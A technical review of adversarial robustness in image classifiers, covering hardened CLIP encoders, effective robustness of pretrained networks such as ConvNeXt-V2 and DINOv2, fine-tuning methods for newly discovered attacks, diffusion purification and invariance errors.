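Developers build CLIP-type image encoders into many other systems, including chat models that accept pictures, so one robust encoder could protect all of them. *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists five methods that harden CLIP by fine-tuning all its weights on attacked images: TeCoA, FARE, PMG-AFT, SLADE and AdvSimplex. Croce and colleagues used CLIP networks hardened this way as perceptual distances.

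Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute, so some researchers tune only the prompt. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". Adversarial prompt tuning replaces the words before the class name with a few adjustable vectors and trains only those vectors, not the image encoder, on images attacked within an L∞ budget.

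Chen and colleagues found a weakness in adversarial prompt tuning. They tuned prompts for a CLIP ViT-B/32 on some of the classes in a dataset of everyday objects, with attacks at 4/255. As training went on, the loss on attacked images stayed steady for those classes but rose for classes left out of training. They attribute this to the prompt learning shortcuts, which are patterns specific to the attack on the training classes. In a toy problem, one feature reliably indicated the class, while another was a stronger clue for the training classes but misleading for new ones. Ordinary adversarial prompt tuning relied on the stronger clue and had 0% robust accuracy on the new classes. To fix this, they train decoy prompts to learn the shortcuts and push the real prompt in a direction unrelated to theirs.

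This failure is on unseen classes, with the same attack throughout. If the explanation is right, a prompt that depends on the particular patterns of an L∞ attack might also do badly against warping or snow, but the experiment doesn't test that.

Tests of these encoders mostly use L∞ attacks. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, compares chat models built on FARE, AdvXL and other encoders at L∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The evidence on unseen attacks is mainly the L2 result for Croce and colleagues' networks and the L1 and L2 results for AdvXL. Nobody seems to have published a UA2 score for a hardened CLIP encoder, although it is technically possible. The comparison between an image and the class texts is differentiable, so the eight core attacks could run through it as they do through an ordinary classifier.

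## What large-scale pretraining adds beyond clean accuracy

Some networks, such as ConvNeXt-V2 and DINOv2, do well on non-Lp attacks without any adversarial training, partly because their clean accuracy is high. To find out whether pretraining adds anything more, a tester has to compare a network's measured UA2 with the UA2 expected from its clean accuracy.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, developed a method for this with unaltered photographs from new sources. Suppose network A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a new one, while network B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on the new set, but it loses 14 points and A loses only 5. Effective robustness, which Li and colleagues later adapted to unseen attacks, compares each network with ordinary networks of the same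 clean accuracy:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard set, acc₂ is accuracy on the new set, and β is a line fitted to networks trained without a robustness method. The fit uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy as a fraction, so predicted accuracies stay between 0% and 100%. A network on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

The line fits photographs very well. Across 78 ordinary networks, R² was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and 0.95 on a set of objects photographed in varied scenes. The full study covered 204 networks, and most special training methods left a network close to the line. Most of the exceptions had trained on far more data, but their gains on ImageNetV2 were small. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above the line. Of two networks trained on 300 million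 Google images, one was 1.1 points above the line and the other was 0.2 points below it.

A method can raise effective robustness while making a network less accurate on both the original and the new test set. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is accuracy on the new set with the method minus accuracy without it. In a test on neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate than the same network without adversarial training.

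In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similarly strong correlations between accuracy on familiar and new data across architectures, training set sizes and training durations, and in satellite and wildlife photographs. The correlation was weaker for some of the artificial corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that it can reverse when noisy data is combined with irrelevant features. A line fitted to accuracy on new photographs may therefore fail for optimised snow or warps, so each suite of attacks needs its own fit.

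### ConvNeXt V1 and V2

Kaufmann and colleagues compared ConvNeXt-V1 and ConvNeXt-V2 networks of equal size on their eight core attacks, but didn't fit a line to the results. The predictions in the table come from a log-odds line fitted to four networks with ordinary supervised training: the ResNet-50 (76.1% clean accuracy, UA2 of 1.6) and the three V1 networks. The last three rows are other networks from the paper.

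| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | UA2 | Predicted UA2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V1 | 28 | 82.1 | 5.1 | 5.9 | −0.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V1 | 89 | 83.8 | 9.7 | 9.0 | +0.7 |
| ConvNeXt-V1 | 198 | 84.3 | 10.6 | 10.3 | +0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 28.6 | 83.0 | 9.8 | 7.4 | +2.4 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 89 | 84.9 | 14.9 | 12.0 | +2.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 198 | 85.8 | 19.1 | 15.2 | +3.9 |
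| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | about 660 | 86.3 | 17.7 | 17.4 | +0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, with ImageNet-21k | 198 | 87.3 | 19.2 | 22.7 | −3.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | about 306 | 86.1 | 27.7 | 16.5 | +11.2 |

Higher clean accuracy explains much of V2's advantage. At 89 million weights, V2 scores 5.2 points more than V1, and the line predicts about 3.0 of those points from the difference in clean accuracy. The remaining gain is small but probably real, because the smallest V2 network matches the UA2 of a V1 network with three times as many weights, despite having 0.8 points lower clean accuracy.

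The leads of the larger V2 networks are less certain because these networks have higher clean accuracy than any network used for the fit. Leaving the ResNet-50 out of the fit makes the line steeper and shrinks the lead of the 198-million-weight V2 network from 3.9 points to 0.5, while the smallest V2 network still leads by 2.8 points.

These leads are also small compared with the effect of adversarial training. The ConvNeXt-Base trained against L∞ attacks has the same clean accuracy as the ordinary ResNet-50, but its UA2 is more than 20 points higher.

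The comparison between V1 and V2 doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because V2 adds both self-supervised pretraining and a new normalisation layer, which rescales the activations inside the network. Results for V1 with the pretraining, or V2 without it, would help separate the two effects, but the paper reports neither. The networks in the first six rows also appear to have trained only on ImageNet photographs, so V2's lead is not evidence that more images help.

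The paper has one rough test of extra labelled data. Adding ImageNet-21k to the training of a V2 network with 198 million weights raised its clean accuracy by 1.5 points but its UA2 by only 0.1. The extra data lowered the network's effective robustness, though one pair of networks is weak evidence.

Increasing network size also helped less and less. UA2 rose by 5.1 points from the smallest V2 network to the middle one, then by 4.2 points to the 198-million-weight network. The huge network, with more than three times as many weights, scored 1.4 points lower. (The body of the paper gives the huge network's UA2 as 19.1, but another table gives that score for the 198-million-weight network, so one figure is probably an error.) Kaufmann and colleagues also report diminishing returns from scaling up the architecture.

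### DINOv2

Meta pretrained DINOv2 without labels on 142 million images, which it selected from a much larger pool of web images because they closely matched pictures in curated datasets, including ImageNet. During training, one copy of the network sees parts of an image and learns to match the output of a second copy that sees other parts. The second copy is a running average of the first. To classify ImageNet photographs, developers can leave the pretrained network unchanged and train only a linear layer on top.

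DINOv2 is 11.2 points above the line, by far the largest lead in the table, but that figure comes from a plain PGD search, which greatly overstated DINOv2's accuracy under L∞ attacks. If the same weakness inflates its UA2, DINOv2 could be about 4 points below the line. Until someone reruns the eight attacks with a stronger search, its result can't show whether large-scale self-supervised pretraining gives effective robustness to optimised attacks.

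### A billion Instagram photographs

The early version of Kaufmann and colleagues' paper tests the effect of extra data more directly. It compares two copies of ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet, one trained only on ImageNet and the other also trained on about a billion Instagram images. The columns other than clean accuracy and mUAR are UAR scores.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | L1 | Elastic | JPEG | Fog | Snow | Gabor | mUAR |
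|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.9 | 20.7 | 26.5 | 1.8 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 5.3 | 13.4 |
| Plus a billion images | 97.1 | 28.3 | 29.4 | 1.9 | 26.2 | 20.3 | 8.0 | 19.0 |

Higher clean accuracy is unlikely to explain the gain of 5.6 points. Among the ordinary networks in the same test, clean accuracy ranged from 84.1% for the very small SqueezeNet to 95.9% for the ResNeXt-101, yet every mUAR was between 12.0 and 13.4. A line predicting mUAR from clean accuracy on this suite would be nearly flat, so almost the whole gain counts as effective robustness.

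Fog and snow account for 60% of the gain. This may be because Instagram photographs include a lot of real weather, but the early team didn't test that. The extra images made no difference against JPEG attacks and raised the UAR scores on L∞ and L2 by only 0.5 and 0.2. The early team concluded that training on more data only somewhat increases robustness to unforeseen attacks, though it helps a great deal on many other robustness tests.

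### Thirty-six models under fixed alterations

Zimmerli and colleagues tested a much wider range of pretrained networks, including DINOv2, CLIP models, and SigLIP and SigLIP 2, Google's image-text models. They did not include DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They used six categories of alteration, none of which uses any information from the network under attack:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast and brightness
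- a mask of coloured circles over the image, at four opacities
- masks made of nested polygons, in seven versions
- the main object cut out and placed on a black or noisy background
- ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities
- the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R

Attack success counts only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack, which removes most of the effect of clean accuracy. Some of the effect remains because a less accurate network is tested on an easier set of images. The overall figure is the mean of the six category averages, so the masks get a third of the weight.

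In fits to one factor at a time, attack success fell by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in weights and by 3.2 for each tenfold increase in images. To separate these two correlated factors, Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted them together. They converted the two logarithms into uncorrelated combinations, fitted a linear function to those, and translated the result back:

attack success = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(weights)

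In this fit, ten times as many images lower attack success by less than half a point, and ten times as many weights lower it by 12.5 points. Two comparisons in the same paper suggest that extra data helps a network of fixed size more than the fit implies. MetaCLIP, a CLIP-type model, comes in two versions with the same architecture, one trained on 400 million images and one on 2.5 billion. Attack success fell from 27.1% to 24.3% with the larger dataset, or about 3.5 points for each tenfold increase in images. For BEiTv2, a self-supervised vision transformer, adding ImageNet-21k to the later supervised training lowered attack success from 25.4% to 20.1%, or about 5 points per tenfold increase.

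The combined fit probably understates the effect of data because it mixes very different kinds of model. For example, the weight counts for the CLIP models appear to include the text encoder, which doesn't process the image.

The effect of model size is clearest in the DINOv2 family, whose four networks were pretrained on the same 142 million images. The table gives mean percentages calculated from the paper's category averages, and its last column gives the highest success rate of any single alteration.

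| Network | Weights (millions) | Images (millions) | Clean accuracy | Mean attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 1.2 | 80.0 | 47.5 | 99.6 |
| SwinV2-L | 198 | 14 | 87.2 | 16.8 | 47.2 |
| SigLIP-SO400 | 878 | 22,000 | 80.8 | 18.9 | 71.7 |
| SigLIP 2-SO400 | 1,136 | 22,000 | 74.1 | 15.6 | 65.9 |
| DINOv2-S | 22.8 | 142 | 80.9 | 32.6 | 95.0 |
| DINOv2-B | 86.6 | 142 | 84.4 | 22.1 | 77.8 |
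| DINOv2-L | 306 | 142 | 86.2 | 12.6 | 43.6 |
| DINOv2-G | 1,140 | 142 | 86.7 | 10.3 | 26.6 |

Mean attack success is 20 points lower for the large DINOv2 than for the small one, while clean accuracy is only 5.3 points higher. The giant model, almost four times the size of the large one, lowers mean attack success by only another 2.3 points, but its highest single attack success rate is 26.6%, compared with 43.6% for the large model.

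### Curated and uncurated images

DINOv2-G has the lowest attack success of all 36 models, although the SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues take this as evidence that selecting images carefully matters more than their number. They also fitted separate lines to models trained on web-crawled data and to the rest. The slopes were almost identical, but attack success was about 6.6 points higher for the web-crawled models at the same number of images.

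The web-crawled group consists mainly of CLIP-type models, which also differ from DINOv2 in how they learn and classify. Most of them match images to class names without training on ImageNet labels, whereas DINOv2's linear layer learns from those labels. Better images may explain part of the 6.6 points, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the difference in training.

Filtering training data can also create weaknesses. A CLIP model trained on Apple's DFN-2B, a set of 2 billion images filtered for quality, had a mean attack success rate of 24.0%, compared with 24.3% for one trained on the larger MetaCLIP set. The DFN model was more robust to colour changes but less robust to heavy masks, with 87.7% attack success under the most opaque circles compared with 77.3% for the MetaCLIP model. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter removed photographs of partly hidden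 objects.

The best training data also depends on the attack. On ImageNet-R, attack success was 4.0% for SigLIP 2-SO400 and 17.9% for DINOv2-G, the reverse of their overall ranking. Web collections contain many drawings and paintings, so the SigLIP models had probably seen similar pictures in training. SigLIP 2's overall result is somewhat uncertain because its clean accuracy in this test was lower than the older SigLIP's, which is odd for a successor and may mean that the test setup didn't suit it.

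### What fixed alterations can show about worst cases

A low attack success rate under a fixed alteration doesn't show that a network is hard to fool, because an attacker with access to the network could search for a more damaging version of the same alteration. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 coped well with random snow but failed almost completely against optimised snow. The fits above may therefore not hold for optimised attacks, where adversarially trained networks do best and DINOv2's advantage is in doubt. Zimmerli and colleagues recommend repeating their study with gradient-based attacks.

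The study is more informative about an attacker who can't see inside the network, such as someone trying to get a picture past a content filter. Even this attacker can do better than the averages suggest by choosing the right alteration. For every model, the most damaging alteration was one of the masks, and the same mask tended to be the worst for all members of a model family. An attacker who knew only that a filter used DINOv2 could choose the opaque circles, which fooled the Base version on 77.8% of the images it had labelled correctly, compared with a mean of 22.1% across alterations.

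### Training on masks, and a comparison with people

Zimmerli and colleagues also tested whether a small network could learn to resist the polygon masks by training on them. They trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s for three more epochs with masks on half of the images. One network saw a single mask shape in one colour scheme, a second saw the same shape in two colour schemes, and a third saw random shapes in both schemes. This is closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training, since they did not optimise the masks against the network. The resulting networks had a clean accuracy between 75% and 77%, compared with 80.0% for the original ResNet-50.

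The training carried over well to new shapes. On masks of five-sided and twenty-sided polygons, attack success was below 16% for all three networks, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for the original network. The training also carried over to masks rotated by 45 degrees and to masks twice as opaque as those used in training. All three networks did worse on a new colour scheme. When shape and colour were both new, the network trained on the most varied masks did better than the other two by 18 points.

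The human test used the polygon mask most damaging to several networks. Six people sorted 25 pictures at each of four opacities into ten classes. The networks chose among the same ten classes but labelled the whole dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Viewer | No mask | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.9 | 89.3 | 52.1 | 26.2 |
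| ResNet-50, trained on one mask | 99.9 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 87.2 |
| ViT-B | 99.7 | 98.2 | 90.0 | 59.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 99.3 | 96.3 | 87.4 | 69.1 |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0 | 99.3 | 95.8 | 86.5 |

People can still recognise the objects under the masks. In the table, they outperformed every model only under the heavy mask, although Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that they did so consistently. Under the light and medium masks, the ResNet-50 trained on one mask scored slightly higher than people did. With only 150 human answers at each opacity, differences of a point or two could be chance.

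Under the heavy mask, that ResNet-50 and DINOv2-B are less than a point apart, although DINOv2-B has more than three times as many weights. Three epochs of training on masked images therefore gave about the same protection as DINOv2's pretraining, but the developer had to know the mask's colours in advance.

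## Adapting a deployed classifier to a newly discovered attack

A developer often learns about an attack only after the classifier is in use. For example, a research group might publish a warp that defeats a deployed classifier adversarially trained on L2 attacks. The developer can retrain from scratch on both attacks, but this takes about a day for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and must be repeated for each later attack. It is quicker to fine-tune the existing network for a short time, at a low learning rate, on images altered by the new attack. Zimmerli and colleagues did this for three epochs on polygon masks, and the gain in robustness carried over to new shapes but not to new colours.

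*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, by Dai and colleagues, defines the goal of adaptation in terms of the network's average loss when the attacker can pick the worst known attack for each image. After a new attack appears, this loss may rise as far as a loose limit, but it must be back under a strict limit by the end of a grace period. The defender chooses both limits and the length of the grace period. The classifier therefore needs some resistance to a new attack before it is adapted, and it has to recover quickly and stay resistant to older attacks. There is no limit on clean accuracy, so the defender has to monitor it separately.

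### Quick fine-tuning

In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2022) fine-tuned networks trained against one Lp attack to resist L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, using three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. Their method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), trains only on L1 and L∞ attacks.

They leave out L2 because a linear classifier that is robust to the allowed L1 and L∞ changes is also robust to L2 changes up to about √(ε₁ · ε∞). Its boundary is flat, so if it cuts neither the set of allowed L1 changes nor the set of allowed L∞ changes, it can't cut a straight line between a point in each. Those lines fill a region that contains every L2 change up to about that size. On ImageNet, with budgets of ε₁ = 255 and ε∞ = 4/255, this is an L2 distance of 2.

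Neural networks aren't linear, so the argument is only a rule of thumb for them. Croce and Hein tested it by fine-tuning a ResNet-18 with several pairs of budgets that had the same product, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. All the networks had similar accuracy under L2 attacks, as the rule predicts.

E-AT repeats three steps.

1. Choose L1 or L∞ for the next batch. The probability of choosing L∞ is e∞/(e₁ + e∞), where e₁ and e∞ are running averages of the network's error rates on training images under each attack.
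2. Run that attack against the current network. On ImageNet it takes 5 steps for L∞ and 15 for L1, which is harder to optimise.
3. Update the weights as in ordinary adversarial training. The learning rate falls tenfold after each third of the training.

If a network misclassifies every image under L1 attacks and 70% under L∞ attacks, about 59% of the first training batches would use L1 attacks, and that share would fall as the network's L1 accuracy improved. The rule made little difference on CIFAR-10, where choosing the attack at random with equal odds gave a union accuracy within 0.7 points of the rule's.

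E-AT saves time mainly by using one attack per batch. For a ResNet-18 trained against L∞, fine-tuning took 160 seconds per epoch with E-AT and 466 with the maximum loss over all three norms, and both reached 42.2% union accuracy. Three epochs of E-AT take eight minutes, while training from scratch with the maximum loss takes about ten hours and reaches 44.0%.

Each cell of the next table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent before and after one epoch of E-AT. The L1 budget is more than three times the 75 that Singh and colleagues used, so the L1 scores aren't comparable with theirs.

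| Network and first training | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 255 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L∞ | 62.9 / 58.0 | 29.8 / 27.3 | 17.7 / 41.1 | 0.0 / 24.0 | 0.0 / 21.7 |
| ResNet-50 from Bai's team, L∞ | 68.2 / 60.1 | 36.7 / 29.2 | 15.6 / 42.1 | 0.0 / 24.5 | 0.0 / 22.6 |
| ResNet-50, L2 | 58.7 / 56.7 | 25.0 / 26.7 | 40.5 / 41.0 | 14.0 / 25.4 | 13.5 / 23.1 |
| DeiT-S, L∞ | 66.4 / 62.6 | 35.6 / 32.2 | 40.1 / 46.1 | 3.1 / 24.8 | 3.1 / 23.6 |
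| XCiT-S, L∞ | 72.8 / 68.0 | 41.7 / 36.4 | 45.3 / 51.3 | 2.7 / 28.4 | 2.7 / 26.7 |

One epoch of fine-tuning, about 13.5 hours of computing, gave every network substantial L1 robustness. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 8 points, and networks first trained against L∞ attacks lost 2.5 to 7.5 points of L∞ accuracy. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned XCiT-S on L1 attacks alone, its L1 accuracy reached 33.9%, but its L∞ accuracy fell from 41.7% to 25.2%, an effect researchers call forgetting. Including L∞ attacks in the fine-tuning prevented most of this loss.

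The network also needs some robustness to begin with. Three epochs of E-AT on an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 lowered its clean accuracy from 94.4% to 66.6% and gave a union accuracy of only 29.8%. All the ImageNet networks have about 25 million weights, so these results don't show whether one epoch would be enough for a network with a billion.

### Fog, snow and JPEG after training on several norms

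Croce and Hein also tested CIFAR-10 networks on attacks from the early edition of Kaufmann and colleagues' suite, none of which the networks had trained on. All are WRN-28-10s except the PAT network, a ResNet-50. The multi-norm networks appear to have trained on several norms from the start, so the test doesn't show whether three epochs of fine-tuning would give the same protection. The last two columns are averages calculated from the others, and all figures are percentages.

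| Training | Clean | Fog | Snow | Gabor | Elastic | JPEG | Average | Average without JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4 | 47.3 | 3.9 | 35.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.3 | 21.6 |
| L∞ | 81.9 | 36.0 | 35.9 | 52.5 | 59.4 | 5.1 | 37.8 | 46.0 |
| L2 | 87.8 | 44.9 | 22.1 | 43.5 | 56.6 | 14.0 | 36.2 | 41.8 |
| PAT | 82.6 | 53.5 | 25.6 | 41.8 | 53.5 | 13.7 | 37.6 | 43.6 |
| L1, L2 and L∞, maximum loss | 80.1 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 53.4 | 58.5 | 33.5 | 43.0 | 45.4 |
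| E-AT | 79.1 | 34.8 | 33.4 | 50.2 | 58.6 | 38.7 | 43.1 | 44.3 |

E-AT beats L∞ training by about five points on average, but if JPEG is left out of the average, the L∞ network does slightly better. Fog is again an exception, since every Lp-trained network does worse on it than the ordinary network.

Croce and Hein report a union accuracy of 15.9% for E-AT and at most 8.6% for networks trained on a single norm. Their union also includes three attacks that change only a few pixels (18 scattered pixels, a 5 × 5 patch and a one-pixel frame). These resemble L1 attacks, so E-AT's training should help against them. The results support multi-norm fine-tuning against unseen attacks that resemble Lp changes, but are no reason to expect better resistance to weather or warps. Croce and Hein ran no such tests on ImageNet.

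### Adapting to one attack after another

Dai and colleagues repeatedly fine-tune directly on non-Lp attacks. In their main experiment, the defender starts with L2 training on CIFAR-10, then learns of a warping attack, an L∞ attack and a recolouring attack, in that order. Initial training lasts 100 epochs and each update lasts 10. The networks are WRN-28-10s, with about 36 million weights.

They compare three ways to choose the attacks for each update. The developer can use only the newest attack, one known attack per batch drawn by Croce and Hein's error rule, or all known attacks on every image with the maximum loss. They also add a penalty to the training loss, both in initial training and in the updates:

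λ · max over x′ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

Here h gives the network's raw class scores, and S(x) contains the images the current attack can make from x. The penalty resembles the variation penalty in Dai and colleagues' earlier paper, but it measures distance from the clean image, so it needs one search instead of two. The experiments use a single-step search.

The argument that this limits forgetting relies on the team's bound on the difference in loss between two attacks. The bound depends on how far each attack can move the scores. If neither can move them far, a network that does well under the new attack can't do much worse under the old one. A similar bound limits how far the loss under either attack can exceed the clean loss.

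The argument is incomplete because it compares two attacks on one network, whereas forgetting is a difference between the network before and after an update, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. Each update also penalises movement only under the attack in the current batch, so an update on the newest attack alone doesn't directly limit movement under the old one. The bound requires a loss that has an upper limit and changes gradually with the scores. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and the error rate, which Dai and colleagues offer as a bounded alternative, jumps from 0 to 1 when a wrong class's score overtakes the correct class's.

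They tested the idea while updating a classifier from L2 attacks to warps. How far the scores moved and the loss gap rose and fell together. Both were clearly lower with the penalty, but still increased as fine-tuning went on.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the first update, when the warp appears. The networks had not yet trained on L∞ or recolouring attacks.

| Update trains on | Penalty | Clean | L2 | Warp | L∞ | Recolour | Union of L2 and warp | Hours |
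|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | no | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | – | – |
| Before the update | yes | 89.4 | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Warp only | no | 80.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 41.1 | 2.8 |
| Warp only | yes | 87.2 | 62.2 | 61.5 | 21.4 | 70.9 | 55.0 | 4.2 |
| One attack per batch | no | 84.7 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 14.4 | 51.1 | 48.1 | 2.4 |
| One attack per batch | yes | 86.0 | 59.2 | 65.1 | 15.4 | 63.3 | 55.8 | 3.5 |
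| Both attacks on every image | no | 83.7 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 12.5 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 4.0 |

Training on the warp alone lowered the unpenalised network's L2 accuracy by 24 points and the penalised network's by under 8. The penalised network also had 48% accuracy on warps before it trained on any, so the company in the example would have been much less exposed while it prepared the update.

Every update reduced accuracy under the L∞ attack, which the defender had not yet encountered. Accuracy fell by 22 points for the unpenalised network that trained on the warp alone, and by 13 to 19 points for the penalised networks. Adapting a classifier to one attack can therefore make it less robust to a later one.

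Forgetting gets worse over a longer sequence of updates. When the network trained only on the newest attack without the penalty, warp accuracy fell from 54.5% to 11.2% after the L∞ update and to 3.9% after the recolouring update. With the penalty, it fell from 61.5% to 25.8% over the same two updates. Drawing one known attack per batch without the penalty kept warp accuracy at 44.8%, so repeating old attacks prevented more forgetting than the penalty. Using both kept it at 58.5%.

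### Union accuracy and training time

After the last CIFAR-10 update, the network with the penalty and one attack per batch had a union accuracy of 34.9% over the four attacks, compared with 29.4% without the penalty. Updating with all the attacks on every image, without the penalty, reached a higher union accuracy of 36.0% in almost the same total time (26.8 hours, against 26.9 for the penalised network). The penalised network had higher clean accuracy (87.6% against 83.6%) and could respond faster to a new attack, since its last update took 3.4 hours instead of 8.5.

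The paper gives the penalised network's initial training time as 17.2 hours in one table and 11.2 in another, so its total time is uncertain. With the lower figure, the total would be about 21 hours. Training from scratch on all four attacks with the maximum loss took 56 to 61 hours and reached 37.4%.

The results on other datasets are less favourable to the penalty. The next table gives union accuracy over the same four attacks after the last update. Sequences that start with L∞ continue with the warp, recolouring and L2, in that order. The model is a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights for ImageNette and the WRN-28-10 for CIFAR-100.

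| Dataset | First attack | One attack per batch | Same, with penalty | All attacks on every image | From scratch, maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 37.2 | 38.2 | 41.5 | 37.4 |
| ImageNette | L2 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 55.3 |
| ImageNette | L∞ | 50.6 | 52.0 | 54.2 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 10.6 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞ | 15.8 | 16.0 | 18.6 | 19.2 |

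The choice of first attack matters more than the penalty. Starting with L∞ gave a higher union accuracy than starting with L2 for every dataset and update method. L∞ is usually the hardest of the four attacks here, so it probably benefits most from the long initial training. Croce and Hein's ImageNet results fit this explanation. There L1 was the hardest attack, and the L2-trained ResNet-50, which already had some L1 robustness, ended with a higher union accuracy than the two L∞-trained ones.

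Updating the classifier with all the attacks on every image beat the penalised method in five of the six rows. A developer with enough compute should probably use the first approach, or retrain from scratch if there is time.

### Preparing for attacks nobody has found yet

Dai and colleagues also tested the initial networks on the eight core attacks of Kaufmann and colleagues' later suite. On average, the penalty raised the accuracy of the L2-trained CIFAR-10 network from 49.6% to 51.8% and left the L∞-trained one at about 51.3%. The gains were much larger on the warp used in the sequence (from 0.8% to 17.4% with L2 training) and on recolouring (from 33.7% to 51.0%). The sequence therefore consists largely of attacks on which the penalty helps most, so a sequence of snow, wood grain and glitches might show a smaller benefit.

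Union accuracy over all twelve attacks (the eight, two Lp attacks, the warp and recolouring) rose from 0.1% to 5.9% with L2 training. A penalty that uses random noise instead of an attack needs less computation and did about as well, at 6.2%. No network in this comparison exceeded 8.4%, so an attacker who could try all twelve would still succeed on more than nine images in ten.

In a separate test on ImageNette, the team fine-tuned networks for 144 pairs of initial and new attacks. Adding the penalty only during fine-tuning raised union accuracy for most pairs, for example by 7.9 points when an L2-trained network was adapted to the snow attack, but it tended to lower clean accuracy. The random-noise penalty, which had helped in initial training, often lowered union accuracy in fine-tuning.

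### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and clean each image before classifying it. In 2022, Weili Nie and others proposed doing this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. To purify an image, the defender adds a moderate amount of random noise, runs the model to remove it, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. The added noise should mask a small adversarial change, and the model then produces an image that resembles its training photographs.

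The noise must be strong enough to disrupt the attack without obscuring the object, so the method suits faint pixel changes. Fog and large warps are harder to remove because they are as coarse as the object itself, and noise that leaves the object recognisable may leave them in place too.

Purification is also hard to test because it is random and passes each image through a large network many times. An attacker needs to average gradients over many runs and calculate them through the whole process. Athalye and colleagues broke several defences that relied on randomness, so a high score under standard PGD is weak evidence that a purifier is robust.

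### Speed, forgetting and access to the attack

Purification needs no examples of the new attack and no retraining, and it can't cause forgetting because the classifier's weights don't change. But it runs a diffusion model for every prediction, which may be too slow for a system that handles many images or must respond immediately. Fine-tuning takes hours for each new attack but doesn't increase the time per prediction.

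Croce and Hein's method is the fastest way to update a classifier, taking one or three epochs, but it covers only Lp attacks and provides limited robustness to other attacks. Dai and colleagues' updates take ten epochs and work for any attack that a developer can run during training. Both methods reduce forgetting mainly by training on old attacks again, so the developer has to maintain working code for every attack added.

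Fine-tuning also assumes that the defender has a working version of the new attack. A published paper usually provides one. An attacker who finds a method privately won't share it, so the defender would have to notice the misclassified images and reconstruct the method from them. Dai and colleagues list monitoring for new attacks as future work. They also suggest that networks may need more capacity as the list of attacks grows, perhaps through weights added at each update.

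## When an attack changes what the image shows

Robust accuracy compares the network's prediction with the original label, which is fair only if the altered image still shows its original class. If fog completely hides a dog, the test counts a failure that no defence could prevent. A small Lp budget usually rules this out, so researchers seldom check the labels of images attacked at 4/255. Fog, snow and glitch attacks don't limit pixel changes in this way, so someone has to check that the attacked images still show their original class.

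An attacker can also change a picture so that people see a different class but the network still predicts the original one. The test then counts the network's answer as correct, even though it is now wrong.

### When a robust network misses a real change

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call these two mistakes sensitivity errors and invariance errors. Let f(x) be the network's label for image x, and O(x) the label people would give it. Both errors result from a change of at most ε to an image that the network labels correctly.

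- In a sensitivity error, f(x′) ≠ f(x) although O(x′) = O(x).
- In an invariance error, f(x′) = f(x) although O(x′) ≠ O(x), and people still recognise some class in x′.

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change to an image x that makes people assign it a different class. Because the norm doesn't match human vision, some harmless changes are larger than ε*(x). Training only on changes smaller than ε*(x) may leave the network open to these, but training on larger changes teaches it to keep the old label on images that people would label differently.

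Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using an L2 change of 19. Moving a black-and-white edge by one pixel takes about 25.9, so any L2 budget that allows this harmless shift also allows the pineapple. The early version of Kaufmann and colleagues' paper used L2 training budgets of up to 18.8. If the photographs were of similar size, the largest budget almost allowed an attacker to swap one small object for another.

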